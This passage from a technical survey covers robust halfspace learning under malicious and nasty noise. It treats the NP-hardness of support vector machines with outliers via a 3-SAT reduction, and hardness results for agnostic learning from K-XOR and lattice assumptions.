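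Knowing D lowers the nasty error from 15% to 10% because it lets the learner notice points that are too common. For each possible target c, Blanc's learner estimates what fraction of the examples an adversary would have had to corrupt to produce the sample if c were true. The estimate accounts for the labels that c gets wrong and for any region that holds more sample points than D predicts. The learner then looks for one randomised rule whose disagreement with every c is at most the estimate for that c. The estimate for the true target is at most η + ε, so the rule's clean error is too. Blanc proved that such a rule exists but had no efficient way to find it, even with a subroutine for minimising disagreements. Klivans and colleagues gave one in September 2026, also in a preprint. For halfspaces, their method uses a sample size proportional to d and polynomially many calls to the subroutine,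 so only minimising disagreements still lacks an efficient algorithm.

### The floor survives a margin and well-shaped clusters

Two heavy points on a line are a contrived distribution, but two common assumptions that make the data better behaved do not allow a lower error. Li (2026) shows this in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, a preprint mostly about the limits of one family of efficient algorithms. The first assumption is that the data come in equally large clusters, each with a log-concave distribution (one whose density has a concave logarithm, such as a Gaussian or the uniform distribution on a ball). The second is that every clean point is at least distance γ from the true hyperplane.

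The construction places one ball around the point (a, a) in the plane of the first two coordinates and another around (a, −a), where a is γ plus the radius of the balls. The two possible targets are the sign of the first coordinate, which labels both balls +1, and the sign of the second coordinate, which labels the first ball +1 and the second −1. Both respect the margin. At η = 10%, the first ball holds eight of nine equal clusters and the second holds one, with 1/9 of the data. The malicious adversary adds wrongly labelled points to the second ball until its labels are balanced, as it did at the point 1. For at least one of the two targets, any learner then has an expected clean error of at least η/(2(1 − η)), or 5.6%, whatever the values of γ and d.

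Blanc's algorithm works for every distribution, so it reaches the same value on clustered data and the constant is exact. But the lower-bound argument needs many small clusters. Each cluster lies entirely on one side of any hyperplane that respects its margin, so two such halfspaces can only differ by whole clusters. With eight equal clusters, two different halfspaces would disagree on at least 12.5% of the data, and at η = 10% a malicious adversary can disguise no more than 11.1%. Li shows that the construction requires at least (1 − η)/η clusters, so it gives no lower bound for data with a few large ones.

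### Whether it matters that the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt

If the adversary can choose which examples to corrupt, the lowest error that a learner with unlimited time can achieve with a deterministic rule rises from 11.1% to 20% at η = 10%. The conversion by Blanc and colleagues limits the increase for efficient learners that must work for every distribution.

The conversion turns an error of τ under malicious noise into an error close to τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. At η = 10%, a deterministic learner has τ = 11.1%, and the formula gives 20%, which is optimal for deterministic learners. A randomised learner has τ = 5.6%, and the formula gives 15%. Blanc proved that this is also optimal, so no better conversion exists in general.

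A nasty adversary can delete clean examples, which only changes the distribution, but it can also see the whole sample before acting. The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Blanc and Valiant, which shows that an adversary who sees the data gains little over one who must commit in advance, if the learner can use a polynomially larger sample. On clean data, a learner lowers the failure probability δ by training on several separate batches and picking the rule that does best on a held-out batch. A nasty adversary can coordinate its corruptions across all the batches, including the held-out one, and Blanc and colleagues give an example in which this method fails. They prove that a more careful procedure works, with a small additional error.

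Because of the equivalence, older results also apply to nasty noise. One is a general conversion by Kearns and Li, which takes an efficient learner that needs m clean examples and makes it tolerate malicious noise at a rate of order (log m)/m. At η = (ln m)/m, a batch of m examples is free of corruption about once in m tries, so the learner has time to keep trying. For m = 1,000, this rate is 0.7%. For halfspaces, m grows with d, so the noise rate this method tolerates shrinks towards zero in high dimension, while the unlimited learner's error stays near η.

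The conversion fails for a fixed distribution. Assuming one-way functions exist, Blanc and colleagues get an arbitrarily large gap from a class of rules that hide a key in their labels. On one part of the domain, the labels are the bits of a codeword, each repeated many times. On the other part, a pseudorandom function generates the labels, which look random to any efficient algorithm that lacks the key. The key can be computed from the codeword with little extra information.

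A malicious adversary can add contradictory copies of a bit but cannot remove the correct ones. The learner sees both labels, so it knows that the bit is unreliable and treats it as erased. The code lets an efficient algorithm narrow the codeword down to a short list despite many erasures, and the learner tests each candidate key on the pseudorandom part. The nasty adversary needs far fewer corruptions, because every codeword contains few 1s and the adversary only has to change those to 0s. The learner then receives a string of zeros, whatever the codeword was, and can predict the pseudorandom labels no better than by guessing.

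A learner can defeat the malicious adversary by noticing contradictions. For learners that ignore contradictory pairs, the gap between malicious and nasty noise is only about a factor of two. Blanc and colleagues can convert any efficient learner of this kind that tolerates malicious noise at 10% into one that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below 5%, with almost the same error. No conversion achieves a smaller factor for all such learners, again assuming one-way functions exist.

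Many simple methods are unaffected by contradictory pairs, (x, +1) and (x, −1). In the averaging rule, the two examples contribute x and −x, which cancel. When a learner counts disagreements, each pair adds exactly one to the total of every halfspace, so it never changes which halfspace is best. But pairs far from the hyperplane can change the solution of a soft-margin support vector machine, because a pair adds 2 to the total hinge loss when |w·x + b| is at most 1, but 1 + |w·x + b| when it is larger. The factor-of-two theorem therefore does not directly apply to this method.

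## Finding the widest margin after discarding outliers is NP-hard

The obvious way to protect a support vector machine from planted points is to let it discard some examples. Ding and colleagues define the support vector machine with outliers as the problem of discarding a given number z of n labelled points so that a hyperplane separates the rest with the widest possible margin. In 2021 they proved that the problem is NP-hard, even in a version with a single class.

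### What discarding achieves

Suppose the clean data are separable and an adversary has replaced z = ηn of the examples. The learner could discard exactly those examples, so the best margin is at least as wide as that of the remaining clean examples. The halfspace with the best margin classifies all the kept examples correctly, so it disagrees with at most ηn training labels and makes at most 2ηn mistakes on the original sample. The same bounds hold for the halfspace with the fewest disagreements. In the ten-point sample with two planted examples at 100, allowing two discards moves the boundary back to 0.

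Unlike a misclassified example in a soft-margin machine, a discarded example adds no penalty wherever it lies, so the adversary gains nothing by moving it further out. But the problem is no longer convex, because the average of two different choices of which examples to discard is not itself a valid choice. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to discard z = 50 of n = 1,000 examples.

In low dimension, the learner does not have to try discarding every possible set of outliers, because at most d + 1 support vectors determine the widest-margin hyperplane of any kept set. Trying every group of up to d + 1 examples takes time of order n^(d+1), up to a polynomial factor. This is polynomial for fixed d, so the problem can only be NP-hard if d grows with the input.

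### Alternating between fitting and discarding

A common shortcut is to fit a hyperplane to some n − z examples, keep the n − z examples that lie furthest on its correct side, and repeat. Neither step can make the margin narrower, and there are finitely many subsets, so the margin eventually stops changing. But the result may be poor, because each hyperplane determines which examples look like outliers.

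Four examples on a line are enough to show this. The examples at −9 and 0 have the label −1, those at 1 and 5 have the label +1, and the budget allows one discard. Discarding the example at 0 leaves a gap from −9 to 1, for a margin of 5. But if the procedure starts without the example at 1, it puts the boundary at 2.5, with a margin of 2.5. The example at 1 is then the only one on the wrong side, so the procedure discards it again and stops.

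Ding and Xu (2015), in *Random Gradient Descent Tree*, made the same complaint about earlier methods for removing outliers from support vector machines, most of which added penalties to the objective and often ended in a local optimum. Restarting from several random subsets would solve the four-point example, but the point set that Ding and colleagues constructed has exponentially many such local optima.

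### Turning a logical formula into points

In the one-class problem, all points belong on the same side of a hyperplane, and the margin is the distance from the origin to that hyperplane. A homogeneous halfspace with unit normal vector w has margin γ on an example (x, y) if w·(yx) ≥ γ, so replacing every example with the point yx turns the search for a homogeneous classifier into the one-class problem.

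The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance has l variables u₁, …, u_l, each true or false, and m clauses such as "u₁ or not u₂ or u₃". The question is whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. Ding and colleagues translate the instance into points with l + 1 coordinates:

- For each coordinate i, they include the two vectors e_i and −e_i, where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere.
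- For each clause, they include a point with α in position i if u_i occurs in the clause, −α if "not u_i" occurs, and 0 otherwise. Its last coordinate is 3α.

Here α is a constant greater than 1/2, and the budget is z = l + 1. With l = 3, the clause "u₁ or not u₂ or u₃" becomes the point (α, −α, α, 3α).

No hyperplane separates both e_i and −e_i from the origin, because the origin is halfway between them. We must therefore discard at least one vector from each pair, and since there are l + 1 pairs, this uses the whole budget for discards. So exactly one vector of each pair stays, along with every clause point. Keeping e_i means setting u_i to true, and keeping −e_i means setting it to false. In terms of labels, each pair is the same example with opposite labels, and the learner has to decide which label to accept.

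The proof's central lemma is that the formula is satisfiable if and only if some choice of discarded points leaves a margin of 1/√(l + 1).

To see why, let t be the average of the l + 1 kept vectors. Each coordinate of t is 1/(l + 1) or −1/(l + 1), so its length is 1/√(l + 1). If all the kept points lie on or beyond a hyperplane, as seen from the origin, then so does t. The margin therefore cannot exceed the length of t, and it equals that length only if the hyperplane passes through t at right angles to the line from the origin to t. The kept vectors all lie on this hyperplane, so only the clause points matter.

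Suppose an assignment satisfies the formula, and keep the matching vectors together with e_(l+1). The projection of a clause point on the direction of t is

(3α + α × (true literals − false literals)) / √(l + 1),

where a literal is a variable or its negation. Each clause has at least one true literal and at most two false ones, so the projection is at least 2α/√(l + 1). This is more than 1/√(l + 1) because α exceeds 1/2. All the clause points lie beyond the hyperplane, and the margin is 1/√(l + 1).

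Conversely, suppose some choice of discarded points leaves this margin. The kept points must include e_(l+1), because with −e_(l+1) the first term would be −3α and no clause point could have a positive projection. If a clause had three false literals, its projection would be (3α − 3α)/√(l + 1) = 0, so its point would lie on the wrong side. Every clause therefore has a true literal, and the kept vectors give a satisfying assignment.

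Ding and colleagues also need to know how much margin is lost when a clause fails. In that case, the vectors from the origin to the clause's point q and to t are perpendicular. The whole segment from t to q must lie beyond the hyperplane, so the margin is at most the segment's distance from the origin, which is ‖q‖‖t‖/√(‖q‖² + ‖t‖²), where ‖q‖² = 12α².

The smallest case has l = 3 variables, the single clause "u₁ or u₂ or u₃" and α = 1. It has nine points in four dimensions, four of which must be discarded. The clause point is (1, 1, 1, 3). If only u₁ is true, the points kept from the other eight are e₁, −e₂, −e₃ and e₄, whose average has length 0.5. The clause point's projection onto the direction of that average is (1 − 1 − 1 + 3)/2 = 1, which is beyond the hyperplane at 0.5, so the margin is 0.5. If all three variables are false, the projection is (−1 − 1 − 1 + 3)/2 = 0, and the margin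 is at most √12 × 0.5/√12.25, or about 0.495.

### How much margin is at stake

The true margin in the all-false case is 0.457, and the exact value can be calculated for any l when α = 1. As in the usual support vector machine, w must satisfy w·p ≥ 1 for every kept point p, so the margin is 1/‖w‖. Each kept vector forces the matching coordinate of w to have absolute value at least 1. If every clause is true, it is enough for all coordinates to have absolute value 1. A false clause subtracts at least 3 from three times the last coordinate, and the result must still be at least 1, so the last coordinate has to rise to 4/3, which is also enough for all the other clauses. The margin therefore drops from 1/√(l + 1) to 1/√(l + 16/9), whether one clause is false or all of them are.

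| Variables l | Margin, all clauses true | Margin, some clause false | Exact relative loss | Loss proved by Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.457 | 8.5% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.302 | 0.291 | 3.4% | 0.38% |
| 100 | 0.0995 | 0.0991 | 0.38% | 0.041% |
| 1,000 | 0.03161 | 0.03159 | 0.039% | 0.0042% |

Both measures of the loss shrink like 1/(l + 1). An algorithm that always came within 0.01% of the best margin could therefore decide 3-SAT for 100 variables, but larger formulas would require increasing precision.

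A (1 − ε)-approximation is a solution that stays within the budget and has at least 1 − ε times the best margin, so ε bounds the fraction of margin lost, not the classification error. A fully polynomial approximation scheme finds such a solution in time polynomial in both the input size and 1/ε. With ε set to a small multiple of 1/(l + 1), the scheme would solve 3-SAT in time polynomial in l, so no such scheme exists unless P = NP.

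An ordinary polynomial-time approximation scheme only has to be polynomial for each fixed ε. Its running time could be n^(1/ε), which becomes exponential once ε shrinks like 1/(l + 1), so the argument does not rule out such a scheme. Ding and colleagues say their theorem excludes a polynomial-time (1 − ε)-approximation "for any given ε", but their construction cannot prove this. On its points, a learner that ignores the clauses, keeps e_(l+1) and picks the other signs at random gets within 0.4% of the best margin at l = 100.

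The alternating procedure fails on the same points. For any assignment, the best hyperplane puts all the kept points on the correct side and all the discarded ones on the wrong side, so the procedure discards the same points again. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ such assignments, and the procedure stops at the first one it reaches.

### An older theorem rules out any approximation

The stronger statement about approximation is still true, and it follows from a result four decades older. In *The densest hemisphere problem*, Johnson and Preparata (1978) studied how to find the hemisphere that contains the most points of a given set. The problem came from political science, where each point records a voter's preferences on d issues and the centre of the hemisphere is a position that a majority is likely to support. They proved that deciding whether some open hemisphere contains at least M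 of the n points is NP-complete when the dimension d is part of the input.

An open hemisphere contains n − z of the points exactly when discarding the other z leaves a positive margin from the origin. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm discards at most z points and always achieves some fixed fraction of the best margin, say 1%. It would then find a positive margin whenever one exists, and linear programming can check the answer, so the algorithm would solve the hemisphere problem. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm that discards at most z points can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best margin.

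The problem is hard even when the coordinates are small and the best margin is not extremely thin. Johnson and Preparata use only the coordinates −4, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 4. They reduce from a problem about clauses with two literals, and when the answer for an instance with v variables is yes, the vector they construct has a margin of at least 0.5/√(v + 2.25). It is therefore hard even to tell whether the best margin is at least this large or zero.

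Ding and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier hardness-of-approximation result for the problem. Their reduction shows that making the margin as wide as possible can be hard even when finding a positive margin is trivial. This difficulty matters less for classification. Every assignment in the 3-SAT construction gives a halfspace that disagrees with exactly l + 1 points, one from each pair, and no homogeneous halfspace disagrees with fewer, so any assignment will do if the goal is only to make few mistakes.

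### Where the theorem does not apply

Both proofs concern worst-case sets of points and proper learners, as is usual for NP-hardness. They do not show that the problem is hard on a sample from a Gaussian or another regular distribution. They also do not rule out a learner that reaches a low clean error with a narrower margin or by discarding more than z points.

A low noise rate, however, does not make the worst case easier. In the 3-SAT construction, we can add any number of copies of the point 2e_(l+1), which lies beyond every hyperplane used above. Enough copies reduce the share of discarded points to 1%, or any other fixed level, without changing the budget or the best margin.

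Ding and colleagues proved their theorem for hard margins and expected soft margins to be even harder. Because of this difficulty, they studied filters that remove suspicious points before training, and analysed one based on clustering.

### Approximation with a larger budget

The obstacle in the hemisphere problem is the exact limit of z discarded points, which Ding and Xu had already relaxed in 2015. Their algorithm aims for a margin at least 1 − ε times the best one, but it may discard (1 + s)z points rather than z, for a chosen s between 0 and 1.

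It builds on Gilbert's 1966 algorithm, which uses the fact that the widest margin from the origin equals the distance from the origin to the convex hull of the points. The algorithm keeps a current point x in the hull. In each step it finds the example with the smallest projection on the direction of x, then moves x to the point nearest the origin on the segment between x and that example. If γ is the best margin and Δ the largest distance between two examples, at most 2⌈2Δ²/(εγ²)⌉ steps are enough, whatever n and d are.

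A planted outlier can easily have the smallest projection, and then it sends the step in the wrong direction. Ding and Xu therefore consider the (1 + s)z examples with the smallest projections. At most z of these are outliers, so at least a fraction s/(1 + s) belong to the best subset, and a modest random sample will probably include one that does. The algorithm cannot identify which one, so it tries every example in the sample, and the attempts branch into a tree.

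The running time is linear in n and d but exponential in the height of the tree, which is 3((Δ/γ + 1)/ε)² ln(Δ/γ + 1). With Δ/γ = 10 and ε = 0.1, the tree has about 87,000 levels. In one set of experiments on synthetic data with 100 coordinates and 10% outliers, Ding and Xu cut the tree off at 10 levels to keep the running time under five minutes, but the guarantee does not cover a truncated tree. The test error rose from about 0.5% to 2.5% as Δ/γ went from 5 to 30. On ten benchmark datasets with 15% of the training labels flipped, the method beat the best of three alternatives eight times. Those tests did not include planted points.

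*Sublinear Time Algorithms for Several Geometric Optimization (With Outliers) Problems* (Ding, 2023) removes the dependence on n by estimating the projections from random samples. It also lowers the exponent to order Δ²/(εγ²), again with some extra points discarded. On the 3-SAT points with α = 1, Δ stays below 5 while γ² is at most 1/(l + 1), so the exponent grows in proportion to l. The algorithm therefore takes exponential time, as expected from the hardness theorem.

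Gilbert's step bound also gives a way to approximate the widest margin without exceeding the outlier budget. When the algorithm runs on the best subset, it uses only a limited number of examples, so a learner can try every sequence of that many examples from the whole sample and check each resulting hyperplane. This takes polynomial time for a fixed ε and a fixed ratio Δ/γ, but with Δ/γ = 10 and ε = 0.1 the polynomial is about n⁴⁰⁰⁰. Small subsets that nearly determine the widest margin are called coresets, and Zimak, Har-Peled and Roth used them in *Maximum Margin Coresets for Active and Noise Tolerant Learning* to obtain a polynomial-time algorithm for large-margin learning with outliers. These results don't contradict the hardness theorem, because Δ/γ grows with the dimension in the theorem's construction.

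### Trimming in regression and principal component analysis

Statisticians met the same problem earlier in regression. Least trimmed squares, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984, fits a linear function to n observations by minimising the sum of the h smallest squared errors and ignoring the rest. A typical choice is h = 0.75n, which protects against up to 25% outliers, according to the preprint *Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* (2026). The preprint describes an algorithm for this method that alternates between choosing which h observations to keep and refitting the coefficients.

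*A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) points out that an exact solution amounts to running one ordinary regression for every subset of size h, although polynomial-time algorithms exist when there is only one predictor. Ding and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Mount and colleagues showing that even approximation is hard in the general case. Exact methods therefore rely on ruling out many subsets at once. Another preprint, *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* (2026), does this with a branch-and-bound search, for a version of the problem that adds a fixed penalty μ for each discarded observation instead of limiting how many can be discarded.

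Principal component analysis, which finds the r-dimensional subspace closest to the data, also becomes hard when the learner may discard outliers. *Refined Complexity of PCA with Outliers* (2019) gives an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in n for fixed d, with an exponent of order d² at worst. It also proves that, for any computable function f, no algorithm achieves any constant approximation factor in time f(d)·N^(o(d)), where N is the input size in bits. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP and implies that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables.

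Even so, *Parametrized Complexity of Quantum Inspired Algorithms* (2021) describes a later algorithm that gets within a factor 1 + ε of the optimum in time polynomial in d, with an exponent on n that depends only on r and ε. This is consistent with NP-hardness because the hard instances need a rank r that grows with d. If the data lie close to a subspace of low, fixed rank, a large number of coordinates does not by itself make the problem hard.

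## Learning from arbitrary data is hard even with little noise

Under standard assumptions, no efficient learner can guarantee an error noticeably below 50%, the error of random guessing, on arbitrary distributions, however small the constant opt is. Even if some halfspace errs on only 1% of the data, an efficient learner can't guarantee an error of 5%, or even 40%. The NP-hardness of discarding outliers doesn't imply this, because a learner that misses the widest margin may still classify well.

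### Learners that must return a halfspace

Johnson and Preparata's theorem implies that finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, but for almost three decades the hardness results for approximate answers were weak. The strongest of those listed in *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (Bhattacharyya, Ghoshal and Saket, 2017) showed that it is hard to come within a factor of 85/84 of the best halfspace's accuracy. This did not rule out a learner that always gets 98% of the examples right when some halfspace gets nearly all of them right.

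Two papers from 2006 closed this gap independently. One is by Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006), in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces*, and the other appeared in its journal version as Guruswami and Raghavendra (2009), in *Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Noise*. Both prove that, for every constant θ > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the following two kinds of sample unless P = NP:

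- Some halfspace labels at least a share 1 − θ of the examples correctly.
- No halfspace labels more than a share 1/2 + θ of the examples correctly.

If an efficient proper learner reached 51% accuracy whenever some halfspace reached 99.9%, running it on a sample and counting its mistakes would distinguish such samples from those on which no halfspace reaches 51%. Reaching 50% takes no learning, since any hyperplane does so with one of the two choices of positive side. Guruswami and Raghavendra's theorem holds even when all coordinates are 0 or 1. Feldman and colleagues also let θ shrink like 2^(−Ω(√log n)) for n points, under the stronger assumption that NP-hard problems have no algorithms running in time 2^((log n)^O(1)).

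The proof by Feldman and colleagues starts from vertex cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph. They use graphs in which each vertex has five edges, where even approximating the size of the smallest cover is NP-hard. Each vertex i gets a variable xᵢ and the equation xᵢ = 0. Each edge between i and j adds the equations xᵢ + xⱼ = 1, xᵢ = 1 and xⱼ = 1, at most two of which can hold at once. Setting xᵢ = 1 for vertices in a cover and xᵢ = 0 for the rest satisfies two equations per edge and one for each vertex outside the cover. The larger a graph's smallest cover, the fewer of its equations can hold at once. For example, the complete graph on six vertices has 15 edges and a smallest cover of five vertices, so the best assignment satisfies 31 of its 51 equations.

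At this stage the good and bad systems differ only by a small constant, and two operations, tensoring and boosting, widen the difference. Tensoring moves all terms of each equation to one side, multiplies the equations in pairs, and replaces each product xᵢxⱼ with a new variable. A product fails only if both of its factors fail, so a system with 10% of its equations failing becomes one with 1% failing. Tensoring also reduces the fraction of failing equations in the bad systems, and boosting raises it again. Boosting replaces groups of k equations with many linear combinations of them. If all k equations hold, so do the combinations, but if even one fails by a clear amount, most of the combinations fail. Alternating the two operations produces systems in which either nearly all equations can hold or almost none can.

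Finally, each equation becomes two nearby points with opposite labels. A hyperplane that separates them with each point on the correct side classifies both correctly, which corresponds to satisfying the equation. Any other hyperplane gets at most one right. So if almost none of the equations can hold at once, the best halfspace gets only about half the points right.

The problem remains hard even when a rule much simpler than a general halfspace fits most of the data. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, proved that finding a halfspace with accuracy 1/2 + θ is NP-hard even when a monomial, such as "x₁ and not x₄", fits a fraction 1 − θ of the examples.

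### Allowing polynomials instead of hyperplanes

A polynomial threshold labels x by the sign of a polynomial in its coordinates, as support vector machines with polynomial kernels do. Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved that letting a learner output such classifiers does not help in the worst case. For every constant degree and every θ > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish samples where some halfspace correctly labels all but a fraction θ of the points from samples where no polynomial threshold of that degree is more than 1/2 + θ accurate. The same holds for any function of a constant number of such polynomials. Earlier work had proved hardness only for degree 2.

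The reduction starts from label cover, the problem of labeling a graph's vertices so that as many edge constraints as possible hold. It represents each possible vertex label by a coordinate and generates examples on which only a rule that relies on a few coordinates can do well. In the simplest version, for halfspaces, a coin toss decides each example's label y, and each of k coordinates is set to y times a tiny number s. Each coordinate is then independently replaced, with probability 1%, by a standard normal value.

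The sign of any single coordinate gives the right label 99.5% of the time. The sign of the sum of all the coordinates is much less reliable, because the few large random values outweigh the signal. With k = 10,000 and s = 0.0001, the signal adds up to about 1 while the noise has a standard deviation of about 10, so the sum has the right sign only 54% of the time. An accurate halfspace must therefore put much of its weight on a few coordinates, which can be used to find a good labelling of the graph. For polynomials of higher degree, Bhattacharyya and colleagues had to test many vertices at once to recover a labelling.

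### Why improper learners need a different proof

These proofs do not apply to a learner that may return any rule. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*, explain that such a learner may fit a sample perfectly even though no halfspace does. If no point appears with both labels, a lookup table is enough, so the learner's success does not show whether the vertex cover was small. They also cite a theorem by Applebaum, Barak and Xiao that many standard ways of deriving hardness for such learners from NP-hardness must fail unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

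Cryptography offered a way around this, but the first bounds were weak. Feldman and colleagues used the security of a cryptosystem by Ajtai and Dwork to rule out improper learners when the noise rate is 1/2 − 1/poly(d), where even the best halfspace barely beats chance. None of the early results ruled out a learner whose error is always within a factor of 1.001 of opt.

Daniely and colleagues proposed comparing samples that a halfspace nearly fits with samples whose labels are random. No rule of moderate length can fit random labels once there are enough of them, so the argument applies whatever form the learner's rule takes. Their hardness proof relied on a sweeping assumption about random constraint problems, which Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer refuted about a year later. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2016) combined the same method with an assumption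 about a problem that researchers had studied for much longer.

### Daniely's assumption and theorem

A K-XOR constraint requires the product of K out of N variables, each +1 or −1, to be +1 after the signs of some of them are reversed. If a formula has far more random constraints than variables, even the best assignment satisfies little more than half of the constraints. The task is to distinguish such a random formula from one in which some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ρ of its constraints.

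When ρ = 0, Gaussian elimination solves the problem. For any constant ρ > 0, the best known algorithms need about N^(K/2) constraints. Daniely assumes that there are constants a > 0 and ρ < 1/2 such that, for every K, no efficient algorithm succeeds with N^(a√K log K) constraints. For large K, this is far below the number that known algorithms need.

Part of the evidence for the assumption is Håstad's theorem that distinguishing formulas of value 1 − ρ from formulas of value about 1/2 is NP-hard in the worst case. The assumption is stronger because it also requires random formulas to be hard to recognise. Researchers have also proved that several broad families of algorithms, including the sum-of-squares hierarchy, fail with slightly fewer than N^(K/2) constraints. The sum-of-squares hierarchy gives the best known results for many problems of this kind.

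Under this assumption, for every constant η > 0 and every c > 0, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error of at most

1/2 − 1/d^c

on all distributions with opt ≤ η. This holds for improper learners and even if every coordinate of every point is +1 or −1. It follows that no efficient learner can keep its error within any constant factor of opt.

Under a stronger assumption, in which K grows like a power of log N, the theorem extends to opt as small as 2^(−(log d)^(1−ν)) for any ν > 0, which tends to zero more slowly than any fixed power of 1/d. The best algorithms that Daniely cites beat chance only when opt is below about (log d)/d, or roughly 0.1% at d = 10,000. Kearns and Li's general conversion tolerates a noise rate of the same order for halfspaces. So under this assumption, the noise rate that efficient learners can tolerate must shrink to zero as d grows, although the exact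 rate remains uncertain between these two bounds.

### From a learner to a test for random labels

Suppose an efficient learner guaranteed an error of at most 1/2 − 1/d^c whenever opt ≤ η. We could run it on examples drawn at random from a large sample, then measure its rule's error on the whole sample. If some halfspace misclassifies at most a fraction η of the sample, the measured error is at most 1/2 − 1/d^c. If the labels are coin tosses, the measured error will almost certainly be higher, provided the sample is much larger than what the learner can memorise.

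For example, suppose a deterministic learner draws 10,000 examples from a sample of 100 million. Recording which examples it drew and their labels takes about 276,000 bits, so the learner has at most 2^276,000 possible outputs. If the labels are coin tosses, Hoeffding's inequality implies that a fixed rule has an error of 45% or less on the whole sample with probability at most e^(−500,000). The probability that any of the possible outputs does so well is therefore below e^(−308,000), so we can tell from the learner's error on the sample which kind of sample it received. In Daniely's proof, the sample size is a polynomial in d with an exponent large enough for this argument to work for the given learner, so the hardness must hold for samples of every polynomial size.

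### From XOR constraints to halfspaces

To complete the proof, Daniely turns each formula into a labelled sample. An assignment to the N variables defines a rule that labels a constraint +1 if the assignment satisfies it and −1 otherwise. Every constraint in the sample starts with the label +1. For each constraint, with probability 1/2, the reduction reverses the sign of the first literal and changes the constraint's label to −1. Reversing one sign also reverses the product, so every assignment makes as many mistakes as before. For a random formula, the new labels are independent coin tosses.

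The rules are still parities rather than halfspaces, so the reduction describes each constraint with many more coordinates, one for each product of up to about ½√K log K entries of a vector that encodes the K literals. A halfspace in these coordinates is a polynomial threshold function of the original encoding.

A polynomial of such low degree can compute the parity of K signs for most inputs, because the parity depends only on their sum. With K = 100, the sum of random signs lies between −20 and 20 about 96% of the time. The sum is always even, so it has only 21 possible values in this range, and a polynomial of degree 20 can take the correct value at all of them. Matching the parity on every input would require degree 100.

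This argument works only if the K signs behave roughly like independent coin tosses under the best assignment, which need not hold for an arbitrary formula. The reduction therefore first checks that every small set of literals occurs about as often as it would in a random formula. For instance, x₇ should appear unnegated in about a K/(2N) fraction of the constraints. If the check fails, the formula is not random, and the reduction can stop there.

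In a simplified version of the proof, the best assignment violates 1% of the constraints and the polynomial errs on another 1%, so opt is at most 2%. To make opt as small as desired, Daniely replaces single constraints with majority votes over groups of them. An assignment that violates 40% of the constraints violates a majority of 101 randomly chosen ones only about 2% of the time, and even less often for larger groups. In a random formula, the majority votes remain as unpredictable as the single constraints.

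### A narrow margin does not help

Daniely extended the theorem to data with a margin, meaning that some vector w with Σ|wᵢ| ≤ poly(d) satisfies y(w·x) > 1 on all but a share η of the examples. The points have length √d, so scaling them to length 1 leaves a margin γ of at least 1/poly(d). The Perceptron needs only polynomially many corrections on clean data with such a margin, but no efficient learner beats chance when a small constant share of the labels is wrong. The theorem does not cover margins that stay fixed as d grows. Known algorithms handle those in time polynomial in d, though exponential in 1/γ.

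For SQ algorithms, the same construction gives a lower bound that needs no unproven assumption. No SQ algorithm that makes polynomially many queries with tolerance 1/poly(d) can guarantee an error of 1/2 − 1/d^c, even if opt is at most 2^(−(log d)^(1−ν)) and the data have a margin of 1/poly(d). The bound covers gradient descent on the hinge loss. Gaussian elimination is not an SQ algorithm, but it also fails on these samples because it requires every constraint to hold.

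Refuting the K-XOR assumption would still not make an efficient learner likely. Feldman and colleagues point out that a learner that beats chance on halfspaces with adversarial labels would yield a quasi-polynomial algorithm for learning constant-depth circuits, because low-degree polynomial thresholds approximate such circuits on any distribution. Bun and Steinke (2014), in *Weighted Polynomial Approximations*, note that learning halfspaces to within ε of opt on arbitrary distributions is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs) from clean data, which has been an open problem for decades.

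### Hardness from lattice problems

An average-case assumption can fail because random instances are easier than the worst ones, as the refuted 2014 assumption illustrates. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2023) proves almost the same theorem from an assumption about worst-case instances. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors, and the assumption is that no subexponential-time algorithm can approximate the length of the shortest non-zero lattice vector to within polynomial factors. Much of modern cryptography relies on the hardness of such problems. Refuting the assumption would require an algorithm that works on every lattice, and Tiegel shows that an efficient learner would yield such an algorithm.

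The theorem rules out polynomial-time learners, proper or improper, with error 1/2 − 1/poly(d), even when opt is as small as exp(−(log d)^(1−c)) for a constant c between 0 and 1. Daniely derives the same result from his stronger assumption, except that the coordinates of his points are all +1 or −1.

Tiegel's construction starts with points in a lower dimension, p. The points are Gaussian in every direction orthogonal to a hidden unit vector u, but along u they lie in thin, equally spaced layers. The layers of points labelled −1 are halfway between the layers of points labelled +1. Under the lattice assumption, no subexponential algorithm can distinguish the points with either label from an ordinary Gaussian cloud without being given u, so the labels look random to any such algorithm.

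Anyone who knows u can predict the labels with a polynomial in u·x that changes sign between neighbouring layers. With p = 100, layers of the same label are at most 1/20 apart. At that spacing, 241 layers, counting both labels, lie between −3 and 3. A polynomial of degree 240 labels all of these layers correctly, and they contain about 99.7% of the points. Using every monomial in x of degree up to 240 as a coordinate turns the polynomial threshold into a halfspace.

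These numbers would give a halfspace in about 10⁸⁸ dimensions. In the theorem, p grows slightly faster than log d, so a running time exponential in p grows faster than any polynomial in d. The construction shows how the difficulty grows, but its distributions look nothing like the data people use to train classifiers. Daniely's points, made of thousands of products of the same few literals, are just as artificial.

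### From wrong labels to planted points

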